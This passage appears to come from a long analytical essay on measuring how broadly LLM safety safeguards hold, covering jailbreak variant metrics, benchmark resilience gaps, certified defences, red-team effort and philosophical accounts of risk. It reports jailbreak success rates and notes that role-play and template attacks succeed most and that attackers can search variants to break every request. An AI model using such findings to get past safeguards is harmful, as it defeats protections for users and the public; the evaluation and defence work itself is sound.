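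Here D(Q‖P) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over inputs of Q(x) · ln(Q(x)/P(x)). It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes this kind of measure as easier to interpret than a worst-case rate, because it doesn't require guessing in advance how large a shift to expect.

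For safeguard B, the easiest way to a failure rate of 2% is to double the tenth condition from 1% of inputs to 2%. The divergence is

0.02 · ln(0.02/0.01) + 0.98 · ln(0.98/0.99) ≈ 0.004.

This is a tiny shift. For safeguard A, no mixture of the ten conditions gives a failure rate above 1%, so I_t is infinite.

The calculation has to use failure rates by condition, as it does here. If a tester applies it to individual inputs, and the safeguard either always or never fails on each one, I_t depends only on the average failure rate. A and B would then both score 0.004, and the measure would provide no information beyond R(P).

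A safeguard with an infinite score can still fail on inputs that P never produces. The divergence is infinite whenever Q includes such an input, so the search for the smallest shift leaves out all such distributions. Safeguard A, for example, could have an infinite score and fail on every request in an eleventh language. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (2024) describes a broader measure that also allows the inputs themselves to change, with two settings that control how much each kind of change counts. For language models, this would again require a meaningful distance between prompts.

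Namkoong and colleagues give a practical reason to measure more than average performance. They trained two models to predict people's use of health care from data available in 2015. The models were almost equally accurate on other data from that year, but their accuracy diverged sharply in later years. But estimating how much conditions must change to cause a large loss of performance takes a lot of data, because the estimate depends on rare inputs, and a test contains few of them.

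### How far an attack reaches

Attackers do not have to accept the mix of conditions in a test, and many attacks come in several variants. Papers often report only the variant that works best. In May 2026, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, proposed two additional measures. Union Coverage is the share of harmful requests for which at least one variant succeeds:

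UC = (number of requests broken by at least one variant) / (number of requests tested).

The Variant Sensitivity Measure compares the best variant with the average one:

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

The measure is 0 if all variants work equally well and approaches 1 if only one of many works. The tests covered two kinds of attack on small open-weight models, using the same 100 harmful requests.

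| Attack and model | Best variant | Mean of variants | Union Coverage | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 variants, Mistral-7B | 81% | 15.9% | 100% | 0.803 |
| 36 variants, Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 7.1% | 85% | 0.864 |
| 36 variants, Llama-3.1-8B | 17% | 2.7% | 43% | 0.842 |
| 9 variants, Mistral-7B | 69% | 39.7% | 88% | 0.425 |
| 9 variants, Qwen3-0.6B | 75% | 51.6% | 93% | 0.312 |

Union Coverage exceeded the best variant's success rate by 18 to 33 percentage points. On Mistral-7B, no single variant of the first attack broke more than 81 of the 100 requests, but the 36 variants together broke all of them.

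These measures describe the reach of an attack, but they can also describe a safeguard if each attack variant is treated as a condition. The success rate of the most successful variant is then the safeguard's worst-case failure rate, and the mean success rate across variants is its expected failure rate if all variants are equally common. The share of requests on which the safeguard held against every variant is 1 − UC, which was 57% for Llama-3.1-8B and zero for Mistral-7B.

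Mistral-7B would look much safer if we counted the variants it withstood. Its failure rate was at most 5% under 20 of the 36 variants, and zero under 15 of them. A tester who picked one of those 15 would have reported no failures, even though the attack could succeed on every request using other variants. Since an attacker can try all 36, the share of requests for which a safeguard holds under every variant matters more than the share of variants it withstands.

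The VSM does not measure a safeguard's quality. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have similar values, though one was far more vulnerable than the other. The value also depends on how many useless variants the researchers include. Without the 15 that never worked on Mistral-7B, its VSM would fall from 0.80 to 0.66.

Union Coverage cannot fall as researchers add variants, and part of any rise may come from the extra attempts rather than from variety. Maple and colleagues collected one response for each request and variant, so they tried each request 36 times. Repeating the best variant 36 times might also have broken many more requests than trying it once, and comparing that result with Union Coverage would show how much variety contributed. The judge's false alarms also accumulate over the 36 attempts.

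### The Resilience Gap

Another approach is to send the same requests with and without a jailbreak. MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, calls the difference the Resilience Gap:

RG = (safe responses without attack, %) − (safe responses under attack, %).

In the notation used here, this is R(Q) − R(P), where P contains plain harmful requests and Q contains the same requests inside jailbreaks. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) reported results for eight open-weight models, using eleven attacks and 24 requests in each of eleven categories of harm.

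| Category of harm | Unsafe, no attack | Unsafe, under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Failure rates rose most under attack in the categories where they were lowest on plain requests, so a low rate on plain requests was not evidence of a low rate under attack.

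The other measures give different impressions of the same results. The worst category's failure rate rose only from 20.31% to 22.66%, which does not reflect the tenfold increase for violent crimes. The number of categories covered fell from five to none at a limit of 10%, but only from ten to seven at a limit of 20%. Grouping the responses by type of attack also changes the worst case. Jailbreaks based on role-play and templates succeeded 35.7% of the time, and several other types between 12% and 15%. The type of attack therefore made more difference than the subject, which a table organised by subject alone would not show.

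A system can have a small gap and still be unsafe. A model that helped with half of all harmful requests, both with and without a jailbreak, would have a gap of zero. Three of the eight models had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, failed to understand the disguised requests, or given answers that the judge misread, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

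The failure rates are uncertain. The team kept only requests that at least two of twelve models had answered unsafely in an earlier screening, so the rates without an attack do not apply to harmful requests in general. The figure for violent crimes is based on only three unsafe responses out of 192. The judge was also unreliable, missing 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagging 37.9% of the safe ones in a set labelled by people.

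Those error rates cannot hold for the whole benchmark. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of all safe responses, even models that never failed would have had a reported unsafe rate of at least 37.9%, but the reported averages were 11% and 19%. The judge's false-alarm rate must have been lower on the benchmark than on the labelled set, but by an unknown amount. Because its accuracy changed with the distribution, the labelled set cannot be used to correct the results.

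### Guarantees over a set of inputs

All these measures use samples, whereas a certificate is a mathematical proof that a safeguard holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. In the strictest form, f(x) = 0 for every x in a set S. Certificates seem well suited to measuring breadth, though their value depends on the size of S and on the assumptions in the proof.

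*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) presents an early method called erase-and-check. The method runs a safety filter on the user's prompt and on many shortened versions of it, and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds no more than a set number of words to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. Any request that the filter flags without the added words is therefore also blocked with them.

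The method is slow, and it blocks more harmless prompts as the number of versions grows. If a filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, checking 21 versions of each prompt would block 19% of harmless prompts.

Other certificates allow the attacker to change words as well as add them. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a guarantee for all versions of a prompt within a certain number of changes. In tests on Llama 3, the defense reduced the success rate of one class of automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%. But a translation or a thorough rewording changes nearly every word, so it would normally fall outside S. The certificate covers an enormous number of inputs, but nearly all of them belong to the same condition.

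A certificate can also fail because its assumptions are false. SmoothLLM is a defence that makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's responses. Its original guarantee assumed that an attack never works once a certain number of characters in the attacker's added text have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) tested this assumption on two older models and found that the attacks' success rate fell gradually instead of dropping to zero. In the fitted curves, the rate levelled off at 1.3% or 4.3%, depending on how the characters were changed.

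They replaced the assumption with a weaker one, that changed attacks succeed with a probability of at most ε. In one example, with ε at 5%, they calculate that a vote among ten copies stops an attack at least 95% of the time. But they estimate ε by testing particular attacks on particular models, and note that it may not hold for other combinations. Whether the proof applies to a new attack is therefore again a question about distribution shift.

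For classifiers, researchers can try to certify a region of the model's internal activations instead of a set of texts. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic language and recorded their final activations on 10,000 toxic examples. They drew a box around these points in activation space. Each classifier's last step is a weighted sum, so its lowest score in the box is at a corner that is easy to calculate. If that corner scores above the blocking threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box.

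No classifier passed, whether the team used one box or several smaller ones. This was partly inevitable, because some of the toxic examples inside the boxes already scored below the threshold. The team then fitted bell-shaped distributions to the activations and calculated how much of each distribution the classifier would block.

| Classifier | Toxic examples caught | Harmless examples flagged | Modelled toxic activations blocked |
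|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 80% |
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 55% |
| BERT, stricter threshold | 100 of 100 | 59 of 100 | 100% |

A stricter threshold raised BERT's coverage from 55% to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of 100 harmless examples. Llama-3.1-8B did best in the ordinary test but scored below GPT-2 on coverage. Llama's activations have so many dimensions that the team had to use a cruder distribution, which may explain the difference.

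A coverage of 80% means an expected failure rate of 20% under the fitted distribution. Coverage therefore measures chance rather than breadth, and is not really a guarantee over a set of inputs. Kezins and colleagues also point out that the method certifies nothing about kinds of harm missing from the examples and checks only the last step of the classifier.

A certificate can also cover a single prompt. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful responses that a model could give to one prompt and add up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed minimum for f(x), because any harmful responses the search missed could only increase it. This can prove that a model is unsafe on that prompt but not that it is safe, and the result does not extend to other prompts.

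### Expert effort

Certificates for current safeguards cover so little that developers rely heavily on people who try to break the safeguards. These testers measure the time or money that a specified team, with specified access and tools, needs to find a bypass. If they are looking for a universal jailbreak, they also have to specify how many forbidden requests it must work for. The UK AI Security Institute's figures of ten minutes and seven hours are measures of this kind.

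When a team finds no bypass, the hours it spent still give a lower limit on the average time needed to find one. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, the 3/n rule puts that limit at H/3 hours after H hours of searching, with 95% confidence. The outside firm spent 74 hours testing Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which gives a lower limit of about 25 hours. This limit applies to similar teams working on the same subject, and the assumption of a constant chance is doubtful because experts learn as they go and may also run out of ideas.

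Effort measures how hard a weakness is to find, not how many conditions it affects. An expert who tried the tenth condition would break safeguard B at once, but one who never thought of it could work for weeks without success. Safeguard A would fail after about 100 attempts on average in any condition, so B could look much stronger than A until somebody published B's weakness.

The effort experts need to defeat a safeguard can also fall while the safeguard stays the same, because attackers share methods and get better automated tools. A figure for expert effort therefore needs a date and a description of the team and its tools. A count of conditions or a worst-case rate over a fixed list would not change for these reasons.

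## Small chances and close possibilities in the philosophy of risk

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard has argued since 2015 that an improbable disaster is not necessarily a low risk, contrary to what most people assume, because a very improbable event may still be one that could easily happen. A failure rate is a probability, so if Pritchard is right, a developer could lower a safeguard's failure rate without making the safeguard any safer.

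The usual view, the probabilistic account, defines the risk of an event as its probability given the available evidence. Professional risk managers often multiply this probability by the severity of the harm. The philosophers in this debate mostly compare equally bad events, so that they disagree only about the chance.

Pritchard's alternative, the modal account, relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. A world is close to ours if little would have to change to turn our world into it. On this account, the risk of an event depends only on how close our world is to the nearest one in which it happens.

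The two accounts usually agree. Pritchard is very unlikely ever to win the Olympic 100 metres, and a great deal would have to change for him to do so. The accounts disagree about events such as winning a lottery.

### The lottery and the bombs

If a lottery draws six balls from 49, a ticket has about one chance in 14 million of winning. Suppose a ticket holder who has not heard the result correctly concludes from the odds alone that her ticket lost. Many philosophers would deny that she knows it lost. Someone who reads the result in a reliable newspaper does know, although newspapers surely misprint results more than once in 14 million times.

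*In defence of the modal account of legal risk* (Pritchard, 2022) explains the difference by how easily each belief could have been false. If a few balls had fallen differently, the first person would still have believed, wrongly, that her ticket lost, whereas the newspaper reader would have read a different result and changed his mind. Pritchard then imagines a lottery that everyone has to enter and whose winner dies horribly. On the modal account, every player is at high risk, however small their chance of winning.

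Courts seem to make a similar distinction. *A unified theory of risk* (Hirvelä and Paterson, 2024) describes two cases in which a bus injures a pedestrian. In one, the only evidence is that the Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses on that street. In the other, all the companies have equal shares of the traffic, and a witness who is 75% reliable identifies a Blue Bus. The company is equally likely to be responsible in both cases, but many people would hold it liable only in the second. This may reveal more about blame than about risk, since it seems unfair to punish a company for its market share.

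Pritchard's best-known argument uses two imaginary bombs, each hidden in a populated area. The first explodes only if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The second explodes only if the weakest horse in the Grand National wins by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a complete sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that each bomb has a one in 14 million chance of exploding and that nobody can interfere with the lottery. Pritchard considers the first bomb far riskier, because only a few balls would have to fall differently to set it off.

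Ebert, Smith and Durbach (2020), in *Varieties of Risk*, presented the two cases to 105 people. Most said they would prefer to face the second bomb, as Pritchard would expect. But when asked about the risk, most judged the two bombs equally risky, and only about a third thought the first was riskier.

The preference may also have explanations unrelated to closeness. People may find a lottery draw easier to imagine than the other chain of events, or they may not believe the stated odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a ten-goal upset in the FA Cup. If the other two events were equally unlikely and all three were independent, the chance of the second bomb exploding would be about one in 125 billion. Preferring the second bomb would then be reasonable on the probabilistic account too.

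Hirvelä and Paterson reply that errors of judgement tend to disappear once people have the relevant facts, but that this intuition persists when people know the probabilities are equal. The survey, however, stated the odds, and most participants judged the risks equal. The bomb cases therefore give only weak support to the claim that our ordinary idea of risk is modal.

### Should anyone care about closeness?

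Even if people did judge risk by closeness, they might be wrong to. *What's Wrong with Modal Conceptions of Luck and Risk* (Yang, 2021) argues that the closeness of a sufficiently improbable disaster gives us no further reason to worry. In 14 million trials of either bomb, we would expect about one explosion.

Pritchard's example of a nuclear power station seems to favour the modal account, but it does not show that closeness matters in itself, because adding a backup safety system normally makes a disaster less probable as well as more distant. If the station has a single safety system, a disaster is close even when that system is unlikely to fail, whereas with a backup it is more distant because two systems would have to fail.

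To separate the two, Yang supposes that a disaster has a 70% chance of happening and that we can choose between two ways to guard against it. One is a set of precautions that would all have to fail for the disaster to happen, which makes it a distant possibility but leaves a 10% chance of it. The other lets the disaster happen only if certain lottery numbers come up, which keeps it a close possibility but reduces its chance to 0.01%. Yang would choose the lottery, and people threatened by the disaster seem to have no reason to choose otherwise.

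Thinking about close possibilities can still be useful when the probabilities are unknown. Engineers who ask what small change would cause a disaster may find a weakness that their estimate of the failure rate left out, and would then have reason to revise the estimate. Closeness would then help them estimate the probability of failure rather than replace probability as a measure of risk.

### Three objections to the modal account

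The modal account requires a way to compare distances between worlds, and "how much would have to change" is not a precise measure. Ebert and colleagues consider a lottery bomb that explodes if five numbers match instead of six, drawn from a larger range. With 99 balls, its chance of exploding is about one in 72 million, a fifth of the first bomb's. But only five balls have to match, so this explosion is arguably closer and, on this account, riskier. The distance between two prompts for a language model is just as hard to define.

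The modal account also leaves out how many close worlds contain the event. Suppose another bomb explodes only if six particular numbers are drawn from 99, a chance of about one in 1.1 billion. It is 80 times less likely to explode than the first bomb, but the account makes them equally risky because in both cases a few balls have to fall in a particular way. Similarly, on this account, someone who loses a bet if a die lands on five or six is at no greater risk than someone who loses only on a six.

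On the modal account, the risk that at least one of several things goes wrong equals the risk of the closest one. Ebert and colleagues point out that some institutions seem to reason this way. Regulators disregard hazards that each fall below some small threshold, and courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt of each element of a crime. For theft, the prosecution must prove that the defendant took the property, lacked permission and meant to keep it. If there is an independent 5% chance of error about each element, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 14%. Hirvelä and Paterson conclude that this reasoning is invalid because small risks add up, and they are surely right about a safeguard that can fail in a hundred ways.

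The third objection is that the modal account makes whatever actually happens maximally risky, because no world is closer to ours than our own. In an example from Ebert and colleagues, someone is about to drill into the wall of an Australian house from the 1970s and wonders about the risk of asbestos. On the modal account, if the wall contains asbestos, the risk is as high as it can be, so a low risk would imply that the wall contains none.

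Pritchard replies by distinguishing the actual risk from a reasonable assessment of it. The person with the drill has incomplete information and can reasonably judge the risk to be low from, for example, building records. If the wall turns out to contain asbestos, this judgement about an objective fact was reasonable but false.

This reply does not fully solve the problem. O'Sullivan and Mace (2024) explain in *Reverse-Engineering Risk* that a person can reasonably judge the modal risk of asbestos to be low only if they are in a position to judge that the wall contains none. Someone who can already judge that has little need for the idea of risk. Their example is a healthy-seeming runner deciding whether to enter a marathon. On the modal account, her risk of cardiac arrest is high if she has a hidden heart condition and low if she does not, but she doesn't know whether she has one. A developer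 deciding whether to release a model is in the same position, since the model's safeguards may have a weakness that nobody has found.

Grossi (2025), in *Are all truths maximally risky?*, argues that everything that happens was maximally risky. On this view, someone who gets shot was not safe from being shot, whatever the odds. Grossi also imagines a man who has unknowingly lived for more than a month above enough buried nuclear waste to kill him. In Grossi's view, the man is at high risk of dying from radiation even if all his evidence suggests that the ground is clean. Grossi thinks the intuition that such risks are low comes from confusing modal risk with probability or with what the evidence supports. The paper still accepts probability as a second legitimate kind of risk.

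This use of "safe" is natural after a failure. If an attacker gets past a safeguard, investigators will say it was not safe against that attack, even if earlier tests gave every reason to expect it to hold. The modal account is therefore better suited to investigating a past failure than to deciding whether to accept a future risk.

### Risk as normalcy

Ebert and colleagues propose a normalcy-based account that keeps some features of the modal account. They call an event abnormal if it would need a special explanation, given the evidence. When the lights in a house start to flicker, the owner looks for a fault in the wiring. No particular lottery result needs such an explanation, because some set of numbers has to come up. On their account, the risk of an event is high if it happens in some very normal world, and low if it happens only in abnormal ones.

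The lottery bomb is therefore riskier than the one that depends on the horse, the football team and the Queen. Unlike closeness, normalcy depends on the evidence, and abnormal things sometimes happen, so a person can judge that the risk of asbestos is low without implying that the wall contains no asbestos.

Risk on this account still does not depend on how often an event happens in normal worlds, so the lottery with odds of one in 1.1 billion is again as risky as the one with odds of one in 14 million. Hirvelä and Paterson add that heads and tails are both perfectly normal results of a coin toss, so the account makes each maximally risky, and getting heads is as risky as getting either heads or tails.

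They also question the normalcy account's link between risk and explanation. A stick of dry spaghetti bent from both ends breaks into three or more pieces, not two. Someone who has broken many sticks expects this to happen again but may still be puzzled about why. On the normalcy account, the risk that the stick will break into three or more pieces is low because the event needs an explanation, even though the person knows it will happen.

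Ebert and colleagues accept that normalcy cannot do everything we want from an idea of risk. They suggest that probability and normalcy are two legitimate kinds of risk, and leave open which to use when they conflict. O'Sullivan and Mace argue that people need the idea of risk to decide under uncertainty, and that normalcy often serves this purpose best. About one marathon runner in 100,000 dies of cardiac arrest during or just after the race. A runner with no symptoms may not know how far that figure applies to her, but she can more easily see that her death would need a special explanation.

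This is a reasonable description of how individuals decide, but it is less useful for an AI company. Its model may receive millions of requests a day, so the company has to plan for events that happen once in 100,000 requests. It also has the staff and data to estimate how often those events happen.

### A hybrid of closeness and proportion

Hirvelä and Paterson try to combine the advantages of probability and closeness in one measure. They give each possible world w a similarity s(w), which is 1 for the actual world and smaller for worlds that are less like it. The risk of an event E is then

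risk(E) = (sum of s(w) over the worlds where E happens) / (sum of s(w) over all worlds).

In one of their examples, five worlds have similarities of 1, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1, which add up to 3. If a disaster happens in the two worlds with similarity 0.7, its risk is 1.4/3, or about 47%. If it happens in the two most distant worlds instead, its risk is 0.6/3, or 20%. Simply counting worlds would give 40% in both cases.

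This measure avoids several of the problems above. A lottery with longer odds is less risky because the disaster happens in a smaller share of worlds. A die roll that loses on a five or six is riskier than one that loses only on a six. An actual event counts for more than a merely possible one but need not have the maximum risk. The measure also gives the result Pritchard wanted for the two bombs, provided neither explodes in the actual world.

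One difficulty is that these scores obey the axioms of probability. Hirvelä and Paterson still deny that risk is just probability. Their theory also requires closer worlds to get more weight, and they think closeness cannot be defined in terms of probability. They describe this requirement as a principled way to assign prior probabilities, the ones we have before looking at the evidence. A defender of the probabilistic account could accept the requirement and claim the theory as a version of their own account.

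Grossi has a different objection to the hybrid theory. The theory gives the actual world the most weight, so if a fair die lands on four, it implies that the risk of a four was slightly higher than the risk of any other number. Grossi thinks that our intuitions about dice are purely probabilistic and that no account that favours the actual world can fully match them.

The theory also requires numbers that nobody has. Hirvelä and Paterson do not explain how to measure the similarity between two worlds, and they assume that the number of worlds is finite. To apply the theory to a language model, one would have to decide how much weight to give a world in which a user makes a typo and how much to give one in which somebody invents a new kind of attack.

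### Safeguards under each account

The even and patchy safeguards from earlier illustrate these accounts in practice. Both have a failure rate of 0.1%, but the even one can fail at random on any harmful request, while the patchy one always fails on the same few.

| Account | A safeguard is safe if | Even safeguard, one attempt | Patchy safeguard, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic | Failure is improbable, given the evidence | Low risk | Low risk, unless people are likely to send the failing requests |
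| Modal | It does not fail in any close world | High risk, since a slightly different random choice is enough | High risk if a failing request is close to what someone actually sends |
| Normalcy-based | Any failure would need a special explanation | High risk, since an unlucky choice of words needs none | High risk if someone could send a failing request without anything unusual happening |
| Hybrid | It fails in few worlds, and mainly in distant ones | Low risk, since only a small share of the close worlds contain a failure | Depends on how many failing requests there are and how close they are |

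The modal and normalcy-based accounts set a standard that the even safeguard could never meet. If its failure rate fell from 0.1% to one in a trillion, failure would still be a close possibility and would still need no special explanation, so a developer would get no credit for the improvement under either account. The improvement does count under the probabilistic account, which can also allow for attackers who keep trying.

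The modal account is more useful for the patchy safeguard, because it draws attention to what an attacker would have to do differently. Pritchard's second bomb seems safe because nobody can easily arrange for the horse, the football team and the Queen all to behave so strangely. A chatbot user may be able to arrange a series of strange conditions by typing them into a prompt. A combination that would almost never arise by chance is then a close possibility for anyone who knows it works. When someone publishes such a prompt, failure becomes much closer, although the safeguard has not changed. Failure also becomes more probable, so a defender of the probabilistic account can explain this too, as long as the probability takes into account what attackers know.

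In Pritchard's power station example, a backup makes disaster a more distant possibility. Adding layers of safeguards around an AI model doesn't do the same if a single prompt defeats them all.

### Goods that have to be secure

Philip Pettit's work suggests a reason to care about improbable failures even if they never happen. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Pettit argues that goods such as friendship and freedom require more than a benefit in actual circumstances. A friend has to be someone who would still help if helping became inconvenient. In Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, Nora's husband lets her do almost anything she likes but has the power to stop her. Pettit argues that she is not free, however unlikely her husband is to use that power.

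If safety were a good of this kind, a low failure rate would not be enough to make people secure. The safeguard would also have to hold under a range of circumstances that might never arise. That breadth would then have value apart from the number of harmful answers it prevents.

Whether this applies to safeguards depends on why we value robustness. We may value a friend's constancy because it shows what they feel about us, but a classifier that blocks dangerous requests has no feelings to show. Nora may object to her husband's power because it makes her his inferior. A similar objection might apply to the company that controls the classifier, but it would concern the company's power, not the failure rate. We may also value robustness because we do not know which circumstances will arise. This reason clearly applies to safeguards, but it makes breadth valuable only as protection against uncertainty.

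### A limit on robust and trustworthy behaviour

All of these arguments assume that a system can be robust in the relevant sense. *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI* (Hornischer, 2026) proves that four plausible requirements for robust and trustworthy behaviour cannot all hold unless the behaviour is trivial.

A simpler result in the same paper shows where the difficulty comes from. Suppose a model's refusals are trustworthy only if they are robust, meaning that whenever the model refuses a request, it also refuses all sufficiently similar ones. A series of chemistry requests might begin with a clearly dangerous one and end with a school exercise, with each request similar enough to the next for this condition to apply. The model refuses the first, so it must also refuse the second, the third, and so on to the school exercise. If such a series connects every pair of requests, the model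 must refuse everything or nothing.

The main theorem does not assume that all requests are connected, or that "robust" has this particular meaning. Hornischer assumes only some basic logic and four principles:

1. Factivity: if a model robustly shows a behaviour on an input, it shows that behaviour on the input.
2. Robustness: whenever a model shows a trustworthy behaviour, it shows it robustly.
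3. Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
4. Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the property of not being easily tricked into it. A model has this property on an input if it either shows the behaviour or robustly does not.

The proof adapts an argument about knowledge known as Fitch's paradox, which derives from the claim that all truths can be known the absurd conclusion that all truths are already known. With refusal as the trustworthy behaviour, and "robustly" meaning "on this request and all similar ones", it goes as follows:

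1. Suppose the model answers a request s but refuses some similar request. It could then easily be tricked into refusing, so on s it lacks the property in Moore-closure.
2. By Moore-closure, that property is itself trustworthy. By Countermodels, there must be a request t on which the property is robustly absent.
3. This means that the model answers t and every request similar to t, and that each of these requests is similar to one that the model refuses.
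4. By Factivity, this holds for t itself, so the model refuses some request similar to t. But it answers every request similar to t, which is a contradiction.

So there can be no request like s. If the model refuses even one request similar to a given request, then by Robustness it also refuses the given request and everything similar to it. The model therefore never answers one of two similar requests and refuses the other.

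Which principle to give up depends on what "robust" means. If it means that behaviour stays the same within a fixed distance of every input, all four principles hold and the triviality is unavoidable. This is harmless when a wide gap separates inputs that should be treated differently, but in subjects such as chemistry and cybersecurity, no such gap separates dangerous requests from legitimate ones.

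A weaker definition lets the distance vary, so that an input near the boundary needs only a tiny margin. Countermodels then fails. Some inputs lie on the boundary, but none is surrounded only by other boundary inputs. Hornischer considers this definition too weak, because almost any image classifier would satisfy it. If a neural network's score changes continuously with the image and the classifier accepts every image that scores above 0.9, each accepted image has some margin, even if the network is badly trained. For text the definition may require even less, since a small enough margin around a prompt contains only that prompt.

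Hornischer finds a third definition more promising. A behaviour is robust at an input if its probability among random variations of that input, with similar variations more likely, is above some threshold, such as 70%. This definition violates Factivity, but the theorem still holds under a weaker principle. Giving up Countermodels again avoids triviality. Suppose the threshold is two thirds and there are only two inputs, and the model refuses the first and answers the second. The model refuses a random variation of the first input with probability 75%, so refusal is robust there. For the second input the probability is 50%, so neither refusing nor answering is robust. Refusal is then robust wherever it happens, even though the model does not refuse every input, but no input gets a robust answer.

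This definition brings back a problem with failure rates. A refusal that holds for 75% of random variations fails for the other 25%, and an attacker can search for those. A much higher threshold would help against random variations, but the choice of distribution would still determine which variations count as likely.

The theorem threatens the central aim of a safeguard less than it first appears to. It concerns behaviours, such as refusing, that a model shows on some inputs and not on others. Developers want "never gives dangerous help" to be true on every input, so for that behaviour triviality is a success. They could try to achieve it by refusing all clearly dangerous requests and everything similar to them. Refusals at the outer edge of this buffer would not be robust, which breaks the Robustness principle for refusal, but an attacker who got past one would still be some distance from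 the dangerous requests. The buffer would also lead to over-refusal, because many of the requests in it would be harmless.

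## Whether breadth reduces to probability

Someone who measures risk purely by probability can agree that a safeguard should work under many conditions, but argue that its breadth is just another failure rate, calculated over a more varied mix of inputs. If they are right, developers can account for breadth by choosing a better distribution of inputs, without measuring it separately.

### The argument for reduction

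The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To compare the ranges of conditions that two safeguards cover, one has to give each condition a weight.
2. Weights that are never negative and add up to 1 are a probability distribution.
3. A decision about a safeguard needs only its expected harm.
4. Therefore, for practical purposes, a safeguard's breadth is its expected failure rate under a wider distribution than the test's.

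If condition c has weight W(c) and failure rate r_c, the weighted average Σ W(c) · r_c equals R(Q) for a distribution Q that picks a condition with probability W(c) and then an input from that condition. In the previous section, safeguard A failed 1% of the time in all ten conditions, while B never failed in nine and always failed in the tenth. With equal weights, A's average failure rate is 1% and B's is 10%, so B's narrower range appears as a higher average failure rate.

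### Ranking safeguards without weights

The premise about weights is false in at least some cases. Suppose a developer repairs B so that it also works in the tenth condition and changes nothing else. The repaired version works in every condition where B did, plus one more, so it has the wider range whatever the weights are.

A similar ranking is possible with mixtures of conditions. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh, Chau and colleagues (2024) take a set of distributions that might describe later use and rank one model at least as high as another if its expected loss is no greater under every distribution in the set. B's failure rate always equals the tenth condition's share of use. A developer who is confident that this share will be between 2% and 30% can therefore choose A, which fails 1% of the time throughout that range, without deciding how likely each share is.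 If the range starts at 0.5%, B is better at the low end and A at the high end, so this method cannot rank them.

A probabilist can reply that such clear cases are rare. In Franco's study, neither model was better everywhere, since Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity but far worse on psychological manipulation. The comparison also has to include harmless requests, or a safeguard that blocked everything would beat all others. Stricter safeguards usually do worse on harmless requests, so it is even harder for one safeguard to be better than another in every respect.

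### Shares that are not probabilities

Mass, length and area all satisfy the axioms of probability when scaled to total 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) explains that nobody counts them as probabilities, because they do not play the right role in our thinking. Among other things, a probability should indicate something about how often events happen and how confident a rational person should be.

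The share of conditions in which a safeguard works need not be a frequency or a degree of confidence. A safeguard that works in nine of ten languages covers 90% of the list, but it does not follow that 90% of requests will be in those languages, or that anyone should be 90% confident that the next one will be. A developer might also weight languages equally out of fairness, because people who speak a small language have as much claim to protection as people who speak a large one. Those weights add up to 1, but they represent how much each language matters rather than how likely a request is to be in it.

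The probabilist could try to turn the share into a probability by treating all the conditions as equally possible, as Laplace did with the outcomes of games of chance. Critics of Laplace object that possibility does not come in degrees, so "equally possible" must mean "equally probable", which makes the definition circular. The share also changes when the tester divides the conditions differently, and the different values cannot all be the right degree of confidence about the same next request.

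The premise that weights form a probability distribution is therefore mathematically correct, but it does not make the weights a forecast. A developer still needs a forecast to know how much harm to expect.

### Attackers who respond to the safeguard

The distribution of later inputs can depend on which safeguard the developer chooses. Suppose B always fails in the tenth language, and a rival safeguard always fails in the ninth. Whichever one the developer releases, attackers find its weak language, and their requests in that language soon make up 60% of all requests. Each safeguard would therefore fail on at least 60% of requests if released. No single distribution gives both safeguards that failure rate, because two languages cannot each make up 60% of requests.

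The probabilist can give a good reply: calculate the expected harm of each choice under the distribution that would follow from it. This keeps the premise that expected harm is enough, but gives up the idea of comparing safeguards under one wider distribution. It also requires the developer to predict how attackers will respond to each choice. If attackers would always find the weakest condition and use only that one, the expected failure rate would equal the worst-case rate, so choosing by the worst case would be a way to minimise expected harm.

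Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, give a simple lower bound on the loss from attackers. Let α be the share of uses that come from an adversary, σ the chance that the adversary gets a forbidden output, and λ the least that such an output costs. If no loss is negative, the expected loss per use is at least

α · σ · λ.

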